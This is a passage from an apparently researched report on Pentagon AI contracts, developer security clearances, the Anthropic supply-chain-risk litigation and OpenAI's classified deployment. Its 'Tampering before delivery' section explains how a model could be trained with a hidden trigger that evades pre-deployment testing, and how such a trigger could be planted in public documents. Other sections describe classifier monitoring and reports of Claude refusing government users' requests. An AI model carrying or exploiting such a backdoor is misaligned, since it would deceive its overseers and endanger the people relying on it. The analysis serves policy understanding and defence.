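The agreements also provide for seminars and for tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined crisis. Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would take part. The Pentagon hoped the sessions would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

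The companies also promised the Pentagon that they would forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that developers have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence. Her objection also applies to security, because a developer is usually best placed to know how easily someone could steal its weights but has commercial reasons not to tell a large customer.

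Some of what the Pentagon agreed to share would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. A benchmark dataset, for example, can show which tasks the military wants to automate and how well current models do them. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already expressed concern in September 2025 about xAI's access to sensitive government data (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). The released agreements show that xAI and the other three companies could receive such material, but The Intercept's reporting does not explain how they had to store it.

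### Security terms: redacted or absent

The Intercept's articles on the documents report no terms on facility clearances, safeguarding of classified material or cybersecurity, but the agreements may still contain them. The reporters were mostly interested in how the military would use the models and may have passed over ordinary security clauses. Officials may also have redacted such clauses. They cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when they withheld descriptions of deliverables that the parties added later, and a developer could plausibly claim confidentiality for a description of its own defenses.

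The requirements could also be in a DD Form 254. The form is normally an attachment, so someone who has only an agreement's main text may not see it. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles many of the Pentagon's public records requests, has released one for an unrelated contract, so it could release a developer's too.

Security terms for the classified work probably exist somewhere. Google's agreement provides for classified briefings, and if its employees learn classified information from the Pentagon during them, the rules of Part 117 apply. The terms could still be modest if the briefings take place in government buildings.

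It is much more plausible that the agreements really contain no security terms for the developers' ordinary systems. No regulation required the Pentagon to include any. It was buying prototypes based on commercial products, in what the CDAO called a "commercial-first approach," and requiring the developers to change how they protected those products would have fit poorly with that.

A dispute over one of the released documents is another reason for caution. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that an early 2026 update to OpenAI's agreement called for models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said it had rejected that wording and that the document was an earlier draft. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing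 the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

The disputed version is later than the 2025 agreements, but it came from the same records search. If the Pentagon's own lawyer could not reliably say which text was in force, the released pages are weak evidence that a clause does not exist.

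### Who signed, and what is known about their clearances

A facility clearance belongs to a legal entity, so the name on each agreement matters.

| Developer | Entity that signed | Location in the Pentagon's notice | Agreement number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | San Francisco | HQ0883-25-9-0012 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | Reston, Virginia | HQ0883-25-9-0013 |
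| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | San Francisco | HQ0883-25-9-0014 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | San Francisco | HQ0883-25-9-0015 |

Anthropic PBC, the company that trains Claude, signed its agreement directly. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. If an agreement requires the signing entity to hold a clearance, the government would have to review Anthropic's own leadership and investors. OpenAI and Google signed through their public-sector units. Either could try to have only that unit cleared and formally exclude its parent, but no public record shows whether either has.

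AIQ Phase is the least familiar of the four. According to HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, its owners founded it in Wyoming in May 2024 and first registered it for federal awards on July 1, 2025, two weeks before it won an agreement with a $200 million ceiling. It probably had no facility clearance when it signed, but it would not have needed one to start on unclassified work.

None of the Pentagon's notices or HigherGov's entries lists a facility clearance for any of the four entities, and the government publishes no list of cleared companies to check them against. HigherGov's entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase include a CAGE (Commercial and Government Entity) code, but this identifies a supplier whether or not it has a clearance. HigherGov gives Las Vegas as OpenAI's place of performance, while the Pentagon's notice puts most of the work in the Washington area. A place of performance does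 not show that OpenAI has an approved classified facility there.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they have staff with security clearances, but those clearances belong to individuals and do not show that the Pentagon's security agency has cleared OpenAI Public Sector or Anthropic PBC.

The circumstantial evidence of a clearance is strongest for Google. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that Google was offering air-gapped systems authorized at IL6 and Top Secret. Whoever runs such a system for the government ordinarily needs a clearance, so some part of Google may well hold one. But an agency or a cleared partner can also run such a system on its own premises, so the authorization does not establish that the entity in Reston is cleared.

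### What makes a model a government version

The four developers' government offerings have similar names but are different kinds of product. Anthropic offers a set of altered models, while the "for Government" names at OpenAI and xAI refer to business programs that include several products. Google's main advantage is owning both the computers and the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) gives the most detail about changes to a model. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, and that only people working in classified environments could get access. It reported that the models:

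- refuse less often when a user gives them classified material;
- understand intelligence and defense documents better;
- are better at languages and dialects important to national security;
- interpret complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysts.

The change in refusals is useful because developers train their ordinary models to be careful with requests that look harmful or illegal, and a document marked Secret can look like a leak. Refusing to summarize it may be sensible on the public internet, but an analyst who reads such documents all day can't work with a model that does this.

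Anthropic did not explain how it made the changes. Developers usually make such changes by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model's weights further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This produces a new set of weights that is the same size and keeps most of the original's abilities. If Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Gov this way, someone who stole the commercial Claude would get most of what makes Claude Gov useful, but not the improvements for intelligence work.

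Anthropic also did not say where it trained Claude Gov. When it announced its Pentagon agreement in July, it said the models ran on Amazon Web Services infrastructure. If it fine-tuned them on its usual computers and then sent them to the classified network, the government weights existed outside that network for a time. The phrase "highest level of U.S. national security" does not name a classification level, and could refer to the importance of the agencies. Under the new agreement, Anthropic planned to fine-tune prototypes on the Pentagon's own data, but it did not say whether that data would be classified.

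In June, along with its award, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Government, a program that brings together its work for public agencies. The program includes ChatGPT Gov, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a customized ChatGPT with administrative controls to help agencies follow security regulations. It can run in Microsoft Azure or in Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for unclassified government work. Such controls let an agency manage who uses the service and how. They are part of the software around the model, so OpenAI could add them without changing the model's weights.

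OpenAI also offered custom models for national security, according to TechRepublic, but there is no public list of changes comparable to Anthropic's. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that all uses under the Pentagon agreement had to comply with its usage policies. This requirement limits what customers may ask for but reveals little about the models. In 2025, OpenAI's most visible classified presence was still on other organizations' computers, in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud and on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos.

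Google needed no other company to host its Gemini models because it runs its own cloud and designs its own AI chips (TPUs). Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, presented the award as a way to speed up both AI and cloud computing at the Pentagon. TechRepublic lists access to TPUs as part of the offer, along with the air-gapped systems and Agentspace, a product for building and using AI agents. Neither source mentions a version of Gemini with different weights.

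Because Google owns both Gemini and the equipment to run it on, it can host a classified copy itself without handing the weights to a competitor's cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic had to trust Microsoft, Amazon or Palantir with their weights. But Google's IL6 and Top Secret authorizations applied to its air-gapped systems, and do not show that anyone was using Gemini on them in July 2025.

xAI announced Grok for Government on the day of its Pentagon award. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, described it as a new unit for winning government business, set up after Musk had spent months cutting other companies' federal contracts. Quartz's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok is now working with the federal government* reported that any federal agency could buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government.

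The GSA (2025) announced in September that civilian and other agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organization until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help install them. The announcement used the names of xAI's commercial models and mentioned no special version. *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department*, in The Blaze, reported that xAI later promised the Pentagon a "government-optimized" family of models. "Government-optimized" could mean new weights, or only different instructions and filters around the old ones.

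### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's broadest AI rollout of 2025 was for unclassified work. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The site operates at IL5, so staff can enter sensitive personnel or logistics records but not classified information.

On December 22, the Pentagon said it would add Grok to its military AI platform. It planned to begin in early 2026 and open the service to all its personnel (Ashraf, 2025, *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk’s xAI To Power Military AI Platform*). A developer needs no facility clearance to supply a model to this platform. The Pentagon also promised Grok's users "real-time global insights," which require a steady supply of outside data. An air-gapped classified network could offer this only if someone kept bringing that data in.

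## 2026: the Anthropic dispute and who controls a model on a classified network

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its limits on how the military could use the model, but Anthropic insisted on keeping two. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier because someone might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued. Much of the argument was about what a developer can still do to its model once a copy is on a classified network, and some of the sworn answers are unusually specific.

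### How contract talks ended in a ban

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's partners already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

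Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Pentagon officials thought a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defense.

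Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

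### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth's formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. They relied on two statutes that have similar aims but different wording, and challenges under the two statutes are filed in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
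| What officials can protect | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's information technology more broadly |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the first designation and the wider bans. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the second designation, though it agreed to decide the case quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). As a result, Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

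In August, Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition, which she read as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. An email from Hegseth's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, also counted against the Pentagon. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here." But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

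A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions about AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

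On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. According to Anthropic, those threats were a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had overturned rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse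 wrote on November 20, so the second designation still stood and Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts.

### The fear of a remote shutdown

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also wrote the four-page memo that justified both designations. He warned that Anthropic might "disable its technology" or alter Claude's behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with back doors. He also feared that Claude would "drift," or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

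A company that sells a model over the internet can do most of this. Each question goes to servers that the developer or its cloud partner runs, and the developer can close an account, tighten a filter or replace the model overnight. Anyone who has used Claude only this way might reasonably assume Anthropic had the same control over the military's copy.

According to Anthropic's sworn evidence, the company does not control its model once it is deployed on a classified network. Its main witness, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, testified that Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and then has no further part in deployment. It cannot see what users type or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The weights are also static, so the deployed model cannot drift.

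Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, comes with one monitoring tool, which gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic can't read the scores, and the tool can't block anything. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, quotes a declaration that the company can influence the military's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment."

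The Pentagon did not contradict any of this. In his first declaration to the court, on March 17, Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second, a week later, he dropped the claim about interference during operations and wrote only about updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers had told Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern." She concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access.

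The testimony addresses the fear of a remote shutdown about as well as a court record can, but it came from Anthropic's own employees and described particular arrangements in which other organizations ran the systems. A developer that operated its own classified cloud, as Google can, might have administrators who could switch a model off.

Michael also reported that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic denies seeking any role in approving operations. Even if Michael's account is right, the company was asking for a promise to call first. If an officer had broken that promise, nobody at Anthropic could have known about it or stopped the model.

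Because Anthropic lacks access, it also cannot protect the classified copy. If an administrator on that network copied the weights, the company would find out only if someone told it.

### How an update gets in

Ordinary software often updates itself by fetching small patches from the vendor. Claude can't do this on a classified network. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply a complete new set of weights. The court evidence, together with the ordinary rules for moving files onto air-gapped systems, suggests a sequence like this:

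1. Anthropic trains the new model and gives it to the Pentagon or the prime contractor.
2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon carry out security tests on it.
3. They also evaluate how it behaves. They give it prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with baseline results from models and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to feedback and requests.
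4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use.
5. Staff on the classified side replace the old weights with the new ones.

The files must cross the air gap before the last step, or earlier if evaluators want to use classified prompts.

The old model keeps running throughout, and the Pentagon can keep using it if it doesn't want the new one. Lin relied on this when she rejected the claim that there had been no time to hear Anthropic's side. A bad update might be dangerous, but the Pentagon would have to approve it first.

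However, a model that is never updated keeps its flaws and falls behind newer ones. Michael has said that the leading developer changes every month or even every week. A military that wants the best available model must therefore accept new weights regularly and rely on its tests each time.

### Tampering before delivery

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic could deliberately train a future model to misbehave and deliver it without telling anyone. Government lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance." Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models would not prevent this, because the tampering would happen on the company's own computers before the handover.

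Lin rejected the argument mainly for lack of evidence. The Pentagon had not shown that its tests would miss such a change, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found anything wrong. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She pointed out that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

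That was a sound answer for a judge deciding whether the Pentagon had justified its action. Whether the tests would catch a poisoned model is a harder technical question. Evaluators can try only a small share of the prompts that users might enter, and a saboteur could make the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of four particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and a billion random test prompts, each containing one sequence, would cover about one ten-millionth of them. Inspecting the weights would not reliably reveal the trigger either.

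A saboteur would also have trouble activating a trigger, because Anthropic cannot send anything into the classified network and the trigger would have to turn up there by itself. A random string of words probably never would. A date, a place name or a type of mission might, but evaluators can test for those more easily. To check whether Claude would quietly do poor work on the military tasks Anthropic objects to, the Pentagon can give it those tasks and examine the results. According to Lin, the Pentagon already tests models on the situations in which it plans to use them. Spies without access to the network could still plant a trigger phrase in public documents and wait for an analyst to import one of them.

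The D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to the opacity of AI models. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are good reasons to be careful with any large language model, including the ones that replaced Claude, so they do not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors.

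Katsas wrote in his opinion that Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon was also uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it less significant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with Claude refusing prompts, but it was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. In a comment to a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation. The company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

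A refusal also differs from sabotage because the user sees it at once and can turn to another tool. But Katsas was right that a developer shapes how its model will behave long before a customer receives it. Anthropic agrees, which is what the phrase "only prior to operational deployment" means. The two courts disagree more about the law than the technology, particularly about whether a company can be a supply chain risk because of restrictions it openly trains into its model, together with doubts about its cooperation.

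Anthropic's best argument about its own intentions is that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract and then poisoned the model, instead of refusing in public and inviting suspicion. The argument is persuasive, but it applies only to the company's leadership. A disloyal employee, or a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the training systems, could tamper with a model during training without Anthropic's consent. The same could happen at OpenAI, Google or xAI. The litigation was mostly about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, so the courts had little reason to examine how well any developer secures the computers it trains its models on.

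### A cleared company with a banned product

The lawsuits also settled whether Anthropic held security clearances, which the Pentagon's contract notices had left open. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and members of its staff held Top Secret clearances too. According to Anthropic's brief, it still held clearances at that level when Hegseth declared its products a danger to national security.

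The two decisions concern different risks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A facility clearance depends on whether the government can trust a company with its secrets. A supply chain designation is based on the risk that someone might use a product to disrupt or spy on the systems that run it. A company with loyal managers but badly protected software could pass the first test and fail the second.

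Anthropic cited its clearance as evidence that the Pentagon had trusted it. The clearance is fair evidence of the company's character, and it makes the sudden description of Anthropic as "hostile" harder to believe. But it is weak evidence about Claude, because DCSA had no duty to examine the model's weights. Likewise, the designation is no evidence that Anthropic mishandled classified information.

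The 18-month review might have informed the first designation if the Pentagon had followed its own regulations. They required the under secretary for intelligence, whose office oversees DCSA, to provide the risk assessment. Michael's office wrote it instead, while Michael was negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after reorganizations in 2025. Lin held that this broke the regulations, which nobody had amended.

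Lin's list of measures agencies took after February 27 includes blocked websites, canceled subcontracts and stop-work orders from the nuclear weapons agency, but no withdrawn clearances. That suggests DCSA did not treat the designation as a reason to act immediately, though it doesn't prove the clearances are still in force. The facility clearance could also lapse for lack of need, since without Pentagon contracts Anthropic would have to find another sponsor, such as an intelligence agency.

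### Removing Claude from classified systems

According to Anthropic, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems when the dispute began. The military therefore kept using it for months after calling it an urgent risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave military organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, in a memo that Lin dates to March 5 and Anthropic to March 6. That period ended at the start of September.

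On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models, which appears to be the latest public figure. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that work in Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months earlier. Michael expected to finish by the end of the month, so the removal is probably complete, but no official has confirmed it publicly.

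Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. It could be the share of users, software programs or requests, and the remaining 10 percent might include systems that are especially hard to change. In any case, the Pentagon had missed its own deadline. The delay is not surprising, because engineers have to connect the new model to existing software and rewrite instructions that they had adjusted to suit Claude, and then evaluators have to check that the results are still good enough.

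Moving work to another model also does not delete the old one. Vincent's report does not cover what happened to the classified copies of Claude, or whether anyone gave Anthropic proof that they were destroyed. A copy left on a server would still work and still be worth stealing. Anthropic cannot check whether any copies remain, for the same reason that it could not shut Claude down.

Michael, who is not a neutral judge, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also said it had been a mistake to depend on any single model. Having several suppliers reduces the harm that a refusal, a bad update or a contract dispute could do. But more companies then send weights into classified networks, and the Pentagon has to guard against tampering at each company.

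### Mythos

While the government defended the designation in court, it was also taking an interest in another Anthropic model, Mythos. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials from several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it.

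News reports from around that time, which Lin cites, indicated that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA is a civilian agency, and by then Lin's injunction had suspended the president's ban. The NSA's deployment is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, where the second designation remained in force.

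There are a few possible explanations. The NSA's use fell within the 180-day removal period. The statute restricts purchasing, and Anthropic told the court that it gave national security customers some cybersecurity help for free, so free access may have fallen outside the statute. The NSA may also have had undisclosed permission. Lin does not say whether either agency put Mythos on a classified network. The model could be useful without one, since agencies also need to find flaws in unclassified software.

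Lin considered the talks about Mythos inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic was a saboteur, and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain them. A partial explanation might be that an agency using a model to find software flaws can check each one before acting on it, while a commander in the middle of an operation may have no time to check anything. Officials could reasonably accept a supplier for the first job and reject it for the second. But that would support restricting particular uses of Claude, and the Pentagon had banned all of them.

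## 2026: OpenAI, Google, xAI and others on classified networks

The Pentagon began lining up replacements for Claude before banning it. xAI had agreed to supply its Grok models for classified systems by February 23, 2026. OpenAI signed on February 27, a few hours after the president's order against Anthropic, and Google signed two months later. On May 1 the Pentagon announced a list of eight companies.

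### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

A defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon to use Grok in classified systems (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Axios could not establish whether Grok could completely replace Claude or how long the change would take.

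SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had acquired xAI earlier that month, and later announcements use different names for Grok's supplier. The Pentagon's May list includes SpaceX but not xAI. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, calls the supplier Starshield AI, after the SpaceX business that serves government customers.

The name matters because a facility clearance belongs to a legal entity. SpaceX has launched spy satellites for years, so some part of it almost certainly holds a clearance, but that clearance would not automatically extend to xAI. A third entity, AIQ Phase, had signed xAI's 2025 agreement. Neither the Pentagon's May announcement nor Axios' report identifies the entity that signed the agreement for classified work.

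### OpenAI's first direct agreement for classified military work

OpenAI's models were already on classified computers, including a supercomputer at Los Alamos. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds, about five weeks after OpenAI released the model to the public (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, 2026). Microsoft's first classified GPT-4 service had taken 18 months, so most of that time probably went into building the environment, after which Microsoft could add a new model quickly.

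This complicates the common claim that Claude was the only frontier model on classified military systems before the dispute. Axios wrote in February that no other model was available in the systems used for the military's most sensitive work. The claim could still be right if no military program was using Microsoft's offering, because a model can be listed in a Top Secret cloud's catalog without being connected to a system like Palantir's Maven.

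Microsoft was the seller in that arrangement. A spokesperson said on February 19 that OpenAI would have to accept "a new or modified agreement" to do classified work directly for the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Four days later, a source told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal," but they reached one within the week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the deal "definitely rushed," The Intercept reported.

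### The architecture OpenAI described

OpenAI published part of the contract and an outline of the system the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud and will not install it on edge devices, which are computers outside a data center, such as those in drones and vehicles. The company presents this as a barrier to fully autonomous weapons, which it thinks would need a model on board. The barrier is not absolute, because a drone with a working radio link could take instructions from a model in a data center. The rule also helps protect the model's weights, though OpenAI does not mention this. An enemy could try to extract the weights from a captured device, and a guarded data center is much harder to capture.

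OpenAI surrounds the model with what it calls its safety stack, software that checks how people use the model. It includes classifiers, typically smaller models that read questions and answers and flag or block some of them. OpenAI says it runs this software itself, keeps "full discretion" over it, and will update the classifiers. This is meant to let the company check independently that the military is not crossing OpenAI's red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop."

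OpenAI did not explain how its staff would do this on a classified network. Under the security rules, the classifiers have to run inside the network because the questions they screen may be classified. OpenAI could still update them without access to the network by preparing each update on its own computers and having the cloud provider carry it across the air gap, much as the Pentagon's partners bring in new weights.

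To check for violations, someone also has to look at what the classifiers flag, and a flagged question on a Secret network may contain Secret information. An OpenAI employee who reads it would need a personnel clearance, and the OpenAI entity that holds the contract would ordinarily need a facility clearance. OpenAI could avoid these requirements by receiving only unclassified totals, such as the number of blocked requests each week. It would then know that something had set off a classifier but not what, and would have a weak basis for saying that nobody had crossed a red line.

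The most natural reading is that some OpenAI employees have accounts on the classified network or work in rooms connected to it. It is unclear whether they can access the weights, or can change or stop the model without the Pentagon's permission.

Anthropic, by contrast, has sworn that it cannot see what users ask its deployed models, and cannot alter the models or shut them down. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon let OpenAI be more closely involved in a running system than Anthropic ever was. Less than a week later, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it feared the company would interfere with a running system.

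This involvement could help protect the model's weights, because staff who watch the system might notice someone copying them. Anthropic has no way to detect such copying. But a spy could recruit one of the staff or steal an account, and regular classifier updates give an attacker more chances to insert malicious code. The Pentagon already runs similar risks with the administrators of any classified cloud.

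OpenAI also argued that its approach was stronger than those of other developers, which it said had relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's testimony partly supports this, though Claude's trained refusals were also a safeguard. OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes." The published excerpts do not make clear what happens if a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful.

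### The March changes and the move to Amazon's cloud

On March 2 OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. The new text bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services, and that serving them would require a new agreement.

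The second change matters more for security because it limits which networks the model can run on under this agreement. It is also less firmly documented, because the contract language that OpenAI published covers only surveillance, and the point about intelligence agencies comes from the company's summary. The summary does not mention Microsoft, which built its Top Secret service for the intelligence agencies. OpenAI's weights may therefore be on networks that those agencies use, regardless of OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon.

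On March 17, OpenAI announced a contract to sell its models to defense and other agencies through Amazon Web Services (AWS), for classified and unclassified use. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026) reported that the contract would enable OpenAI to carry out the February agreement. AWS had also hosted Claude in Palantir's Secret environment, so the Pentagon could change developers without leaving Amazon's cloud. OpenAI now has two cloud providers for government work, Microsoft and Amazon, and has to trust both with classified copies of its models.

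### The released contract modifications

The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's February 27 modification through its public records lawsuit. Of the documents it described in September, only this one covered a deployment on classified networks. Its reporters were still waiting at the time for the equivalent documents from the other developers.

Under the modification, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberwarfare. In its February post, OpenAI had described them in milder terms, as "forward-deployed" engineers "helping the government."

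Engineers at a military headquarters would be working under line 11a of a contract security specification, which covers contractors that see classified information only at someone else's site. OpenAI could send many engineers on these terms without the government inspecting any of OpenAI's buildings.

Officials redacted the full text of a section titled "System Oversight." Judging by the title, it may well explain who monitors the running system and what OpenAI's staff can do to it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received on Google and xAI. The Pentagon has not released those companies' agreements for classified work, where an oversight section would most likely be, so the comparison means little for now.

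The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from another document in the release, P00003, which lists work that OpenAI would do for the Pentagon, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models." It defines these as models that OpenAI designs for national security and that rarely refuse requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon call the document a draft, and a Pentagon spokesperson told The Intercept that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

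On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. This is some evidence against the claim that the P00003 document was only a draft, but the signatures are on a separate paper, and the two sides could have had a different text of P00003 in mind. On February 19, OpenAI was still saying that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, so what it signed on February 6 presumably did not cover classified networks.

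The February 27 modification, which does cover them, keeps the heading about Mission Models, but officials redacted the text under it. OpenAI therefore probably agreed to refine some kind of special model for national security, but outsiders can't tell how often it may refuse requests. This need not contradict OpenAI's statement that it is not supplying models with their "guardrails off," since a model can be more willing to discuss a classified report and still refuse to help with a chemical weapon.

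If OpenAI makes these models by further training, they have their own weights, which could be more dangerous if stolen than those of the commercial models. A thief who wants to misuse a commercial model first has to train away its refusals, and a model that seldom refuses needs less of that training.

### Google's amendment

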